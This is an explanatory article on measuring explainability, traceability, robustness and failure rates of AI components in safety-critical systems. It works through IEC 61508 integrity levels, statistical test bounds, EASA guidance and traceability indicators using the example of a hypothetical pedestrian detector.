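# Metrics for explainability, traceability, safety, robustness and failure rate in safety-critical AI development

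## The development lifecycle and what counts as a metric

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, railway signals, anti-lock brakes and the dose controls of radiotherapy machines. Engineers have built such systems from electronics and software for decades, and now also use trained models in them, most often neural networks. An AI component is such a model together with the processing before and after it, and it is one part of a larger system. Developers have to show that the system is safe enough before it goes into service. Five properties come up repeatedly in that work: explainability, traceability, safety, robustness and failure rate. Engineers disagree about which of these anyone can measure, and about what a good score would prove.

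Much of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety functions that electronics and software carry out. Railways, factories and carmakers have standards in the same family, while aviation has its own. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report on using AI in such functions, takes its core definitions from IEC 61508. In these definitions, safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a hazard is a potential source of harm.

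### From hazard analysis to operation

A hypothetical car has a camera and a pedestrian detector. It brakes automatically when the detector reports a person in its path.

Work on it starts with the car and the street, before anyone has chosen a model. Engineers list the hazards and derive two things from them, which the International Electrotechnical Commission distinguishes in a short guide to its standard (IEC, 2004). Hazard analysis gives the safety function, which is what the equipment must do, and risk assessment gives the safety integrity, which is how likely the equipment must be to do it. In the IEC's example, a machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, and lifting the cover by 5 mm must stop the blade within one second. The equivalent for the car is braking early enough to stop short of the person. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024)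 leaves this analysis to the vehicle level, so the team that builds the detector takes the result as given.

That team then writes requirements and defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the component is meant to work (for example, lit city streets at up to 60 km/h without snow). The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a promising approach in which developers split the domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a crosswalk, and engineer the training data to reach a different accuracy in each. The system also needs a way to detect when the car leaves the domain. If that detector relies on a camera and another trained model, it will make errors too.

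Developers next estimate how much data they need. They train a first model on a modest dataset, plot its accuracy against the number of examples, and extrapolate from this learning curve how many more examples they need to reach the target. The examples also have to reflect the variation found on real streets, and human annotators have to label them correctly, because a missing or badly placed box around a pedestrian can damage performance.

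Training fits the model to those examples. The usual procedure minimises the average error over the whole data set, which tends to favour common cases over rare ones. Developers can counter this by weighting errors in dangerous scenarios more heavily. They also calibrate the model's probabilities, so that nine in ten of the detections it scores at 0.9 contain a pedestrian.

Engineers verify that the component meets its requirements and validate that it is fit for its purpose. The National Academies say a separate team should do both, using its own data. That team measures error rates and calibration for each scenario, attacks the component with deliberately altered inputs, and checks whether it relies on shortcuts, as did one classifier that used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

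Integration moves the model from the developers' computers to the chip in the car. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper from the French defence and aerospace company, draws the lifecycle as a W for this reason. The first V ends with a model that meets its requirements in the learning environment. At the end of the second, engineers run the model on the target hardware with the same test data plus extra cases. They also measure memory use, power use and worst-case execution time, since a detector that gives the right answer too late has not met its requirement.

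In operation, a system encounters things that are missing from its data set, such as a new kind of vehicle. The operator has to notice them, collect examples, retrain the model and verify it again. ISO/IEC warn that as the model keeps changing, its behaviour drifts away from what engineers tested.

### What changes when behaviour comes from data

In ordinary software, engineers refine requirements into a design and the design into code. Every component has a written functional specification, and a reviewer can ask which requirement a given piece of code serves. The National Academies observe that for a learned component, the specification is the set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example for every possible image, so the specification stays incomplete, and safety depends on the assumption that the model behaves sensibly between its examples. Writing down the missing part isn't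 easy either, because it is unclear how one would specify, in terms of pixels, that a picture contains a car.

IEC (2022), an overview of the standard, cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. Specification was the primary cause in 44% of the incidents, against 15% for design and implementation. The sample is small, and presumably none of the incidents involved a trained model. Still, the study suggests that learned components lack a written specification at the stage where conventional projects most often went wrong.

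### Faults, errors and failures

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues give the standard definitions of failure, error and fault in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose the detector's training images contain almost nobody in a wheelchair. That gap is the fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When a wheelchair user crosses the road and the network computes a low score instead of a high one, that is an error. If the score stays low in frame after frame, the component reports no pedestrian and has failed. The car may not have failed yet, since the driver or a radar can still trigger the brakes. Machine-learning engineers, however, use "error rate" for the share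 of wrong outputs, which are component failures in this vocabulary.

Avižienis and colleagues also say that a system can meet its specification and still fail because the specification described the intended function badly. This is hard to rule out when the specification consists of examples.

IEC 61508 divides failures by their origin. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, as when a relay wears out. Systematic failures follow deterministically from a cause in the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation, and only a change to one of these removes them. Software doesn't wear out, so all of its failures count as systematic. A detector's misses are systematic too. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* that a network normally gives the same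 output for the same image, unless its designers have built in a random element. Chance comes in through which images arrive. For cars, ISO also distinguishes between a malfunction and a functional insufficiency. The wheelchair case is an insufficiency, because nothing broke and the component wasn't good enough for the situation.

### Integrity levels

An integrity level is a grade of required rigour, set by how much harm a failure could do. IEC 61508 has four, called safety integrity levels or SILs, and ties each to a band of failure probabilities. Lundteigen and Rausand list them in *Concepts and Requirements* as follows.

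| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act. The per-demand column is for functions that act at most once a year, and the per-hour column is for functions that act more often or continuously. The columns differ by a factor of 10⁴, which is roughly the number of hours in a year, so they agree for a function that faces one demand a year.

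The per-demand figure determines how much a safety function reduces risk. In an example from IEC, a plant without protection would have one fatal accident in ten years. A SIL 1 function that fails on one demand in 80 would cut the risk by a factor of 80, to one fatal accident in 800 years.

Cars and aircraft have their own scales, ASIL A to D and DAL E to A. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues write that the target at the top of these scales is around 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 114,000 years, while AI developers often regard 99% accuracy as excellent. Accuracy is measured per output rather than per hour, so the size of the gap depends on how often the system produces a critical output. With one critical output every 100 hours, 99% accuracy means 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, five orders of magnitude above the target.

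The bands look like something a developer could test software against, but IEC doesn't use them that way. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, a support page that reproduces IEC's own explanation, states that a developer can in general demonstrate the numbers only for random hardware failures. Software has no SIL in isolation. "SIL 3 software" is shorthand for software whose developers used techniques suited to a SIL 3 function, and assessors judge that qualitatively. The safety engineer Peter Ladkin describes the device that makes this work: according to Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, the standard deliberately attaches no probability to systematic failure and gives a component a non-numerical "systematic capability" instead. (Some engineers go further and hold that software has no failure rate at all.)

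The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps this arrangement. It acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, then lets a developer treat the numerical target as achieved once the project has met every requirement in the standard. A function that runs on software can therefore be certified to SIL 3, which sets a numerical failure target, without anyone having measured how often the software fails.

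The draft offers less for trained models. It covers one class of AI software on its own and a second class only in combination with a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For a third class, its stated scope includes only the hardware that runs the software. The first class is for AI technology that existing standards can already handle, which probably excludes a pedestrian detector. Neither document is finished. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition, and part 3 of the companion, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

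### The five properties

The IEC stated in 2004 that nobody can determine safety without considering the whole system and its environment. The invented car could have a perfect detector and still be unsafe because its brakes are worn. If it never exceeded walking pace, even a mediocre detector might do no harm.

The other four are properties that engineers can assess on the component. Its failure rate is how often, per demand or per hour, its output violates a safety requirement. Robustness is the degree to which its outputs stay acceptable when something disturbs the inputs, such as rain on the lens, a failing sensor or an attacker's sticker. Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links between requirements, data, model, tests and behaviour in operation. After a miss, an engineer can use these links to find which requirement covered the case and which images trained the model for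 it.

Explainability is the hardest to define. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues take it to be the extent to which a system can explain a decision in a form a human can understand. This definition doesn't require the explanation to be true. A stricter one is the degree to which a given person can get a correct and usable explanation of why the component gave an output. The person matters because a developer checking whether a model relies on snow in the background as a shortcut needs a different explanation from a driver whose car has just braked for no visible reason.

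All four depend at least partly on the system. A failure rate counts violations of a safety requirement, and that requirement comes from the analysis of the vehicle.

### From a metric to a success criterion

A metric is a defined procedure that turns observations of a component, or of its development, into a number. For example, the share of pedestrians a detector still detects after a specified amount of blur is a metric, but the statement "the detector is robust" is not. The share of requirements with at least one linked test is also a metric. A metric alone doesn't determine whether something passes or fails. Thales asks for machine-learning requirements that come with satisfaction criteria, metrics and confidence scores. A complete success criterion for the pedestrian detector might look like this:

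| Part | Entry for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Unit | Misses per encounter; a miss is a pedestrian in the car's path whom the component does not report in time to stop |
| Data | 10,000 independent encounters from the operational design domain, none of them used in development |
| Threshold | At most 1 miss per 1,000 encounters |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Stage | Verification, before integration into the car |

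The threshold in this example is arbitrary. The other entries matter as much. If the unit were frames instead of encounters, a two-second crossing filmed at 30 frames per second would count as 60 tests, even though the images are nearly identical and the detector will probably get most of them right or wrong together. The word "independent" in the data entry rules out this kind of counting. The confidence entry is needed because a detector can pass by luck on a particular sample. A detector that passes at the verification stage may still do worse on the car's own chip, so a pass applies only to the stage where it was measured.

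Suppose the test produces 4 misses. The observed rate is 4 in 10,000, or 4 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. Suppose also that the car meets one such encounter per 100 hours of driving. Then the rate per hour is

4 × 10⁻⁴ misses per encounter × 0.01 encounters per hour = 4 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour,

or one miss in 250,000 hours. Against the IEC 61508 bands, purely as an illustration, the per-encounter figure lands in SIL 3 and the per-hour figure in SIL 1. The detector is the same in both cases. The two-level difference arises because it faces demands about a hundred times as often as the once-a-year rate at which the columns agree. Even a car that someone drives for only 300 hours a year would have three encounters in that time, so the per-hour column applies and the less flattering figure is the relevant one.

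## The view that an AI component has a failure rate that should be measured

Counting 4 misses in 10,000 encounters assumes that the pedestrian detector has a failure rate, although IEC 61508 assigns no probability to systematic failures. People who want to measure the rate reply that the inputs vary by chance, so the share of encounters that end in a miss is a property of the detector and its surroundings. A random sample of encounters gives an estimate of that share.

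This reasoning is older than neural networks. Testers of conventional software have long run programs on inputs in the proportions that users produce, a practice known as operational or statistical testing. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, carry it over to trained models. The usual metric in that tradition is the probability of failure on demand. Their equivalent for a classifier is the probability of misclassification per random input:

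λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies input x and 0 if it doesn't. Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability density of x as the next input in use. The same model can therefore have different values of λ in two cities with different traffic.

Trained models arguably need this kind of testing more than ordinary code does, since nobody can predict the result of training from the design. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) point out in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that a model that works on three or four inputs may fail on another among them. They conclude that any relevant measure of how the model relates to reality has to be statistical.

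### Functional trustworthiness

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, who work at a software research centre, a university and the certification company TÜV Austria, want to test for a property they call "functional trustworthiness". They criticise a draft of the EU's AI Act, which in their view demanded a huge volume of documentation but set no testable level of quality. They compare their proposed test to a randomised drug trial. Their approach requires a definition of the application domain precise enough to draw random samples from, minimum performance requirements derived from a risk analysis, and a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples. They consider human oversight, logging and protection against attacks secondary.

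Under their rules, testers must draw the sample at random after training has ended, and no information about it may reach the training process, even through the engineers' knowledge. A fixed official test set for certification would break this rule, because developers would profit from passing it and nobody could rule out that some of its content had entered training.

TÜV Austria audits AI systems against a catalogue that grew out of this work. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes a version limited to applications of low criticality and to supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version and lists mistakes that auditors have found. Some developers had put frames of the same video in both the training and the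 test data, so the test partly measured memorization. Others had used data only from Germany, Austria and Switzerland for a system meant for all of Europe, or had imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of recording them.

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) criticizes the catalogue behind the 2021 paper for not being public, which prevents other auditors from using it directly. The accuracies that Schweighofer and colleagues require in their published examples, 90% and 99%, are also far less strict than the failure probabilities that IEC 61508 sets for its higher levels.

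### From a confusion matrix to failure modes

A single error rate is too coarse for a safety analysis, because a missed pedestrian and a false alarm have different consequences. Suppose that, besides the 10,000 encounters, the testers run the detector on 50,000 separate minutes of clear road, and it raises one false alarm in each of 25 of them. They can put all the results in a confusion matrix, a table of the true situation against the component's report:

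| | Pedestrian in the car's path (encounters) | Clear road (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Component reports a pedestrian | 9,996 | 25 |
| Component reports nothing | 4 | 49,975 |

Each cell with wrong outputs corresponds to a failure mode, a particular way of failing. The 4 misses give a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter that the component fails to trigger the brakes. The 25 false alarms give a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per minute, or 0.03 per hour, for braking when nobody is there, which could cause a rear-end collision.

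Some machine-learning metrics don't translate this way. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and in this test it is 9,996 out of 10,021, or 99.8%. But the test had one pedestrian encounter for every five minutes of clear road, whereas the car meets one per 100 hours. In use it would produce 0.01 genuine alarms per hour and 0.03 false ones, so its precision would be about 25%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of encounters and clear road. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate carry over to a different mix, as long as the pedestrians and roads are similar.

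*AI Safety* (2025), a paper from a European helicopter conference, links the metrics of a two-class classifier to its failure modes and uses this to set requirements on the metrics. A classifier with more classes can make more kinds of error, only some of which are dangerous. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a traffic-light classifier makes a safety-critical error if it labels a red light green, while labelling a green light red only affects performance. Late detections have no separate cell in the confusion matrix, and here they count as misses.

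### How far to trust 4 misses

A detector whose true miss rate is 8 × 10⁻⁴, twice the observed one, would still produce 4 misses or fewer in about one test out of ten. Testers therefore report an upper confidence bound. For 95% confidence, this is the rate p at which 4 misses or fewer would turn up in only 5% of tests:

Σ C(10,000, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, with k running from 0 to 4

C(10,000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k encounters end in a miss. The solution is about 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, so the detector narrowly meets its criterion of at most 1 miss per 1,000 encounters. With 5 misses, the bound would be 1.05 × 10⁻³ and the detector would not meet the criterion, even though the observed rate would be half the threshold.

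Schweighofer and colleagues use a required accuracy of 90% to show the effect of sample size. A classifier that gets 94 of 100 samples right doesn't pass at the 5% significance level, because a classifier with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well with probability 0.117. A classifier that gets 188 of 200 right has the same observed accuracy but passes, because the probability drops to 0.032.

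At one encounter per 100 hours, the detector's upper bound comes to 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, or about 9 in a million hours. That is just inside the SIL 1 band. (Targets near 10⁻⁹ per hour would take vastly more testing, even without a single failure.)

Reliability engineers often prefer the inverse figure, the mean time between failures. If the rate is constant, this is 250,000 hours at the observed rate and about 109,000 hours at the upper bound. Misses would be rare for any one car at either rate, but a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would together have about 1,200 misses a year at the observed rate and about 2,700 at the upper bound.

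Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, apply failure rates and mean time between failures to AI systems in general, using OpenAI's system status data as a case. A status page shows when a service was down or degraded, which is useful for measuring availability, but it wouldn't show wrong answers from a working model. They also note that AI systems don't age like machines. A new version is supposed to be better than the old one, and a model can get worse quickly when its input data changes. Either kind of change makes a constant failure rate doubtful, so a mean time between failures calculated across several versions may not be accurate for any of them.

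### Frames, encounters and hours

The formula for the upper bound assumes independent trials, so the choice of unit matters. The 10,000 encounters have 60 frames each, or 600,000 frames in total. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame of 4 encounters and gets all other frames right. It has then failed on 240 of the 600,000 frames, and the observed rate is still 4 × 10⁻⁴. But if a tester enters 240 and 600,000 into the formula, the upper bound falls from 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. The detector now seems to pass comfortably, although the test data are the same.

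Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n observations come in clusters of m, and the correlation within a cluster is ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With ρ = 1 the 600,000 frames are worth 10,000, the number of encounters. Even with ρ = 0.5 they are worth only about 19,700.

A detector's failure rate per frame does not determine its failure rate per encounter, because errors in different frames can be correlated. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames and an encounter lasts 60 frames. If the errors were independent, the detector would miss the pedestrian in all 60 frames with probability 10⁻⁶⁰. If it always got the 60 frames right or wrong together, the probability would be 10%. Testers are therefore better off counting missed encounters directly.

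Converting to a rate per hour adds further uncertainty because the frequency of encounters varies. A taxi in a city centre might have an encounter every 10 hours instead of every 100, which would raise the upper bound for the same detector to 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, outside the SIL 1 band.

### Nine steps from metrics to safety requirements

The most detailed official example of this kind of conversion comes from aviation, in Issue 02 of the concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (2024). Like IEC 61508, EASA's guidance does not quantify the reliability of ordinary software. For a trained component, however, EASA wants metrics that let engineers empirically estimate the probability of each relevant failure mode. These estimates should be conservative where the safety assessment is quantitative.

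The table paraphrases the nine steps and applies them to a version of the pedestrian detector with invented numbers per frame.

| Step | What the developer does | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the model's inputs and outputs and the conventional processing around it | Camera frames go in and boxes come out; a tracker combines the boxes over time |
| 2 | Establish the failure modes | Missed pedestrian, false alarm |
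| 3 | Choose metrics and provisional thresholds | Share of pedestrians missed per frame, at most 10% |
| 4 | Translate the metrics into probabilities of failure | 8% measured, so a probability of 0.08 per frame |
| 5 | Bound the generalisation gap and set margins | Add 2 percentage points |
| 6 | Repeat the translation with the margins | 0.10 per frame |
| 7 | Analyse how post-processing changes the probabilities | The tracker reports a person after 3 detections in 5 frames |
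| 8 | Study where errors are high and find mitigations | Many misses at dusk; add a radar or restrict use |
| 9 | Derive the safety requirements | Limits on the miss rate, the tracker and the hours of use |

Step 7 can make a large difference. EASA expects post-processing to improve performance or reduce the impact of model failures in most cases. The tracker cuts the probability of a miss in a five-frame window from 10% to 0.9% if the detector's errors in successive frames are independent, but leaves it at 10% if the errors always occur together. EASA similarly warns that a developer who duplicates a function for redundancy should check that the errors of the two copies are uncorrelated.

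EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. At first, it also plans not to accept AI components that include items at design assurance levels A or B, the two most demanding, so the most critical functions will not depend on these calculations for now. In 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 for comment, which extends the guidance to further techniques and to systems with more automation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a separate rulemaking proposal that began the agency's move from guidance to formal rules on AI trustworthiness.

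### The generalisation gap

Steps 5 and 6 use two kinds of error from learning theory. The in-sample error, E_in, is a model's average error on the data that developers used to build it. The out-of-sample error, E_out, is its expected error on new data from the same domain. E_out is usually larger because training fits the model to peculiarities of the development data. The difference between the two is called the generalisation gap. EASA suggests defining E_in with a metric that reflects the hazard, then estimating E_out from E_in and a bound on the gap.

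It allows two ways to get that bound. One uses the complexity of the model. In the simplest textbook version, a developer picks one model out of M possible ones with the help of n independent examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ

E_out ≤ E_in + √( ln(M/δ) / 2n )

A small network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With a million training examples, the square root in the bound is about 3.3, which is useless as a margin because the error can't exceed 1. Sharper bounds exist, but this one shows why it is hard to bound the error of a large network. EASA anticipates that margins may be too high, and suggests that developers then constrain the learning process further or change the system's architecture.

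The other way is to evaluate the finished model on data that was not used to build it. There is then only one candidate, so M is 1, and the margin for 10,000 encounters at 95% confidence shrinks to 0.012. This is still much looser than the 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ from the exact calculation, because the general formula does not account for how rare misses are. A developer with a good independent sample can skip E_in and bound E_out directly, as the Austrian audits do.

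### One region of the domain

Both methods bound an average. EASA states that the bounds hold "for almost all data sets on average over all inputs". "Almost all data sets" refers to the confidence level, since an unlucky sample can give a misleading result. Averaging over all inputs is the bigger problem for safety.

Suppose wheelchair users make up 0.1% of the encounters. A detector could then miss 92% of them and nobody else, and its overall miss rate would be 9.2 × 10⁻⁴. The test contains only about ten wheelchair users. Even if the detector finds all ten, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for this group is 26%.

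Testers can sample rare groups more heavily and give each its own threshold. Nessler and colleagues allow extra samples from critical regions, provided that the testers adapt the performance measure and justify the change mathematically. Schweighofer and colleagues warn that each additional test is another chance of a false pass, and describe a standard correction that divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. Adding regions doesn't make passing easier if the component must pass in all of them, but the correction matters when the developer can release the component for whichever regions it passed, or can retrain it and try again.

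### Weighting regions by how often they occur

If wheelchair users make up a larger share of a test set than of people on the street, the raw error rate on that test set no longer estimates the error rate in use. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a system that sorts metal parts into faulty and intact. 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red, and the system classifies 85% of the blue parts and 5% of the red parts correctly. Its accuracy is 69% on a random sample of production and 45% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the sampling method to interpret them.

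The remedy is to estimate the failure probability λᵢ in each region separately, and weight it by the share Opᵢ of inputs in use that fall in that region:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

A test of the pedestrian detector with deliberate oversampling might go like this:

| Region | Share of encounters in use | Test encounters | Misses | Miss rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On foot, by day | 80% | 5,000 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00016 |
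| On foot, at night | 19.9% | 4,000 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.00020 |
| Wheelchair | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |

The raw rate is 55 misses in 10,000, or 0.0055. The weighted rate is about 0.0004, close to the result of the original test. But this test also shows that the detector misses one wheelchair user in 20, a failure rate that a threshold on the weighted total would not detect.

Dong and colleagues apply the same formula at a much finer scale, dividing the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate the operational profile from collected data, and λᵢ by sampling inputs within each cell and counting the misclassifications. In one experiment, the inputs are points on a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. The plain average of λᵢ over the cells is 0.0030. The estimate weighted by the operational profile is higher, at 0.0049,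 because the errors cluster near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also common.

The error on Dong and colleagues' ordinary test set is 0.018, almost four times the weighted estimate. They attribute the difference to the model's robustness, but their labelling method may also contribute. When a cell contains no collected data, they label it by a vote among the model's own predictions, so they count the model as right even if it is consistently wrong throughout the cell. The 97.5% upper bound they report, 0.0049, also looks too low. It follows from their formula only if the figures they list as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound is about 0.0088.

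Images pose another problem because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and check only a random sample of cells. The estimate then depends on how well the compression preserves the relevant information.

### Whether the test sample matches use

All these estimates assume that the test sample, or at least the weights, reflects the conditions of use, and critics can fairly say that this is often untrue. Dong and colleagues concede that the assumption may fail, because developers usually collect balanced data so that the model performs well on every category, and may not know the operational profile when they collect it. The 95% confidence level doesn't account for this mismatch, because it covers only random variation in sampling from whatever source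 the testers used.

A proper sample is hard to get for the pedestrian detector. At one encounter per 100 hours, 10,000 encounters take a million hours of driving. A developer would probably stage most of them on a test track or simulate them, but those encounters would not be random draws from the street. Nessler and colleagues accept that the effort is large and call it inevitable for many applications. They allow synthetic samples in part, again with a mathematical justification for the particular case.

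Schweighofer and colleagues mainly reply to the objection that a failure rate refers only to a stated domain. They compare a model to a kitchen knife, whose probability of failing to cut a vegetable would likely differ between private households in Europe and in China. They therefore say developers should describe in words how one could collect a random sample, including the sensors, the region and the people involved, clearly enough that independent engineers would understand it the same way. They acknowledge that readers will still interpret such a description slightly differently, and rely on the legal idea of an average informed user.

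Weighting helps if the mix of encounters changes after the test. Suppose a city runs the car near a hospital, where 2% of encounters are with wheelchair users, 20% are with people on foot at night, and the rest are by day. Using the miss rates from the table, the developer can calculate without a new test that λ rises from about 0.0004 to about 0.0014. The calculation works only for regions that were in the test, and only if the miss rate within each stays the same. It can't cover a type of vehicle or clothing that nobody thought to include, which is one reason to continue monitoring after release.

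The reply seems right but incomplete. A measured rate with a stated domain is more informative than an accuracy figure without one, and other people can check the assumption behind it. But the claim that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 depends on a judgement about the sample as well as on the statistics, and for rare encounters that judgement may well be weaker than the statistics.

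## The view that safety comes from a controlled process, with traceability as its measure

Aviation and automotive engineers try to control how ordinary software is developed rather than estimate its failure rate, because every software failure comes from a mistake in development. They specify, review, test and document each step, with more rigour for more dangerous functions.

According to EASA, assessors in aviation usually accept that the risk of a mistake leading to a failure is low enough if the developer has followed recognised methods throughout development. The probability calculation then covers the hardware that runs the program and the inputs it receives, and adds nothing for the program itself.

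A program can still contain mistakes after a controlled development process, and a second copy would repeat them. EASA notes that engineers handle such errors through the system's architecture and common mode analysis, a search for causes that could disable several parts at once.

This approach requires evidence that people followed the process, some of which comes from traceability, but it doesn't require a million hours of driving.

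### Links that engineers can count

*Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) lists several standards that require traceability, including IEC 61508, DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for the functional safety of cars.

A trace can be as simple as a comment above a function in the source code, giving the number of the requirement that the function implements, as in an example from *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018). Engineers usually write these comments by hand. Tracing is useful mainly because it exposes gaps. If an engineer can't find a requirement for a piece of code, the code may be unnecessary, or it may add a function nobody wanted. A requirement without any code has often been forgotten.

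Several indicators follow from this, some of them specific to trained models:

| Indicator | How to count it | What a gap may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Forward coverage | Requirements with at least one linked test, divided by all requirements | A requirement nobody has checked |
| Backward coverage | Tests or pieces of code with at least one linked requirement, divided by all of them | Unwanted functions, missing requirements |
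| Orphans | Number of items without a required link | The particular items to investigate |
| Data lineage | Data items with a recorded origin and version, divided by all data items | Data of unknown quality |
| Reproducible training | Training runs that someone can repeat from the records with the same result, divided by all runs they try to repeat | Missing settings, lost data versions |

Suppose the pedestrian detector has 20 requirements and 150 tests. 18 of the requirements have a linked test, and 141 of the tests have a linked requirement. Then

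forward coverage = 18 / 20 = 90%

backward coverage = 141 / 150 = 94%

What the two requirements without tests cover matters more than the 90% figure. If one of them concerns wheelchair users, the team has a serious gap, whereas a missing test for the format of a log file could probably wait. EASA wants an analysis confirming that test cases cover all requirements, so 90% would not be enough for an aircraft.

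The percentage also depends on how finely engineers divide the requirements. If they split one of the 18 tested requirements into five and link all five to the existing test, forward coverage rises to 22 out of 24, or 92%, without any additional testing. Separate percentages for training data and tests also don't show how many requirements have both. If 16 of the original 20 requirements have linked training data, the number with both data and a test could be anywhere from 14 to 16, so developers have to count complete chains to find out how many requirements are covered from end to end.

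Some orphans are legitimate. Choices about data, training and the target chip lead to requirements, such as a minimum image resolution, that may not follow from any higher-level one. EASA calls these derived requirements. It asks developers to validate them and pass them to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment, who can check whether the requirements create a new hazard.

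### Data and training runs

For trained models, EASA extends the chain to the data. Developers should be able to trace each data set to its source through every intermediate version, and show that they can reproduce each operation on it. They should also use version control for the collected data, the final training, validation and test sets, and the tools that transformed the data.

These records can reveal some of the mistakes that auditors have found. If every frame carries the number of its source video, a short program can list the videos that appear in both the training and the test data. Without the numbers, someone would have to compare the images.

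Suppose 97,000 of the detector's 100,000 training images have a recorded origin and version, so data lineage is 97%. That may be acceptable if the other 3,000 are ordinary daytime scenes. If they include most of the images of wheelchair users, the team lacks origin and version records for the data it most needs to check.

Ready-made networks are harder to trace. Developers often start with a network that someone else has trained on a large general collection of images, then train it further on their own images. The 97% counts only the developer's images. EASA lets developers who use ready-made models rely on the supplier's documentation for several of the training objectives. If the documentation is insufficient, the objectives apply in full, and a developer who can't get the supplier's data may find them difficult to meet.

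For Aravantinos and Diehl, reproducibility requires enough information to determine the trained network uniquely. This includes the data, the network's architecture, the random seeds, the learning parameters, the software and hardware versions, and the loss function, which measures the network's error during training. If someone repeats ten recorded runs and gets the same weights in seven, 70% of the runs are reproducible in this sense.

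EASA also asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible, but connects this to low variance, meaning that the result depends little on which examples are in the training data. It separately asks for an analysis of how replaced data points, labeling errors and different random starting values affect the result. A team could fix the random seed and reproduce every run exactly, even if another seed would have produced a detector that misses twice as many pedestrians. To find this out, the team would need to train with several seeds and report the spread in results.

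### Where the chain breaks

DO-178C calls for low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers generally can't write these for functions that need a neural network. If engineers could break "detect a pedestrian" down that far, they could program it by hand. Engineers tried to do this in computer vision for decades, and neural networks outperformed their hand-written programs.

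Aravantinos and Diehl replace the low-level requirements with the training data, architecture and learning settings that the training software needs to produce the network. A handwritten description of the network's layers and a large set of weights take the place of the source code. An engineer can link the requirement to detect wheelchair users with the description of the layers, but the link explains nothing because every other detection requirement would have the same one.

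Individual weights can't be traced to requirements either, because training adjusts them all together to reduce the error over all the examples. In 2018, Aravantinos and Diehl rejected the idea of using a tool to link each weight to the images that influenced it most, because nobody could interpret the role of a particular neuron and a reviewer would learn nothing from the link. Better methods of interpretation might make such links informative, but detecting a wheelchair user would probably still depend on many neurons that also serve other requirements.

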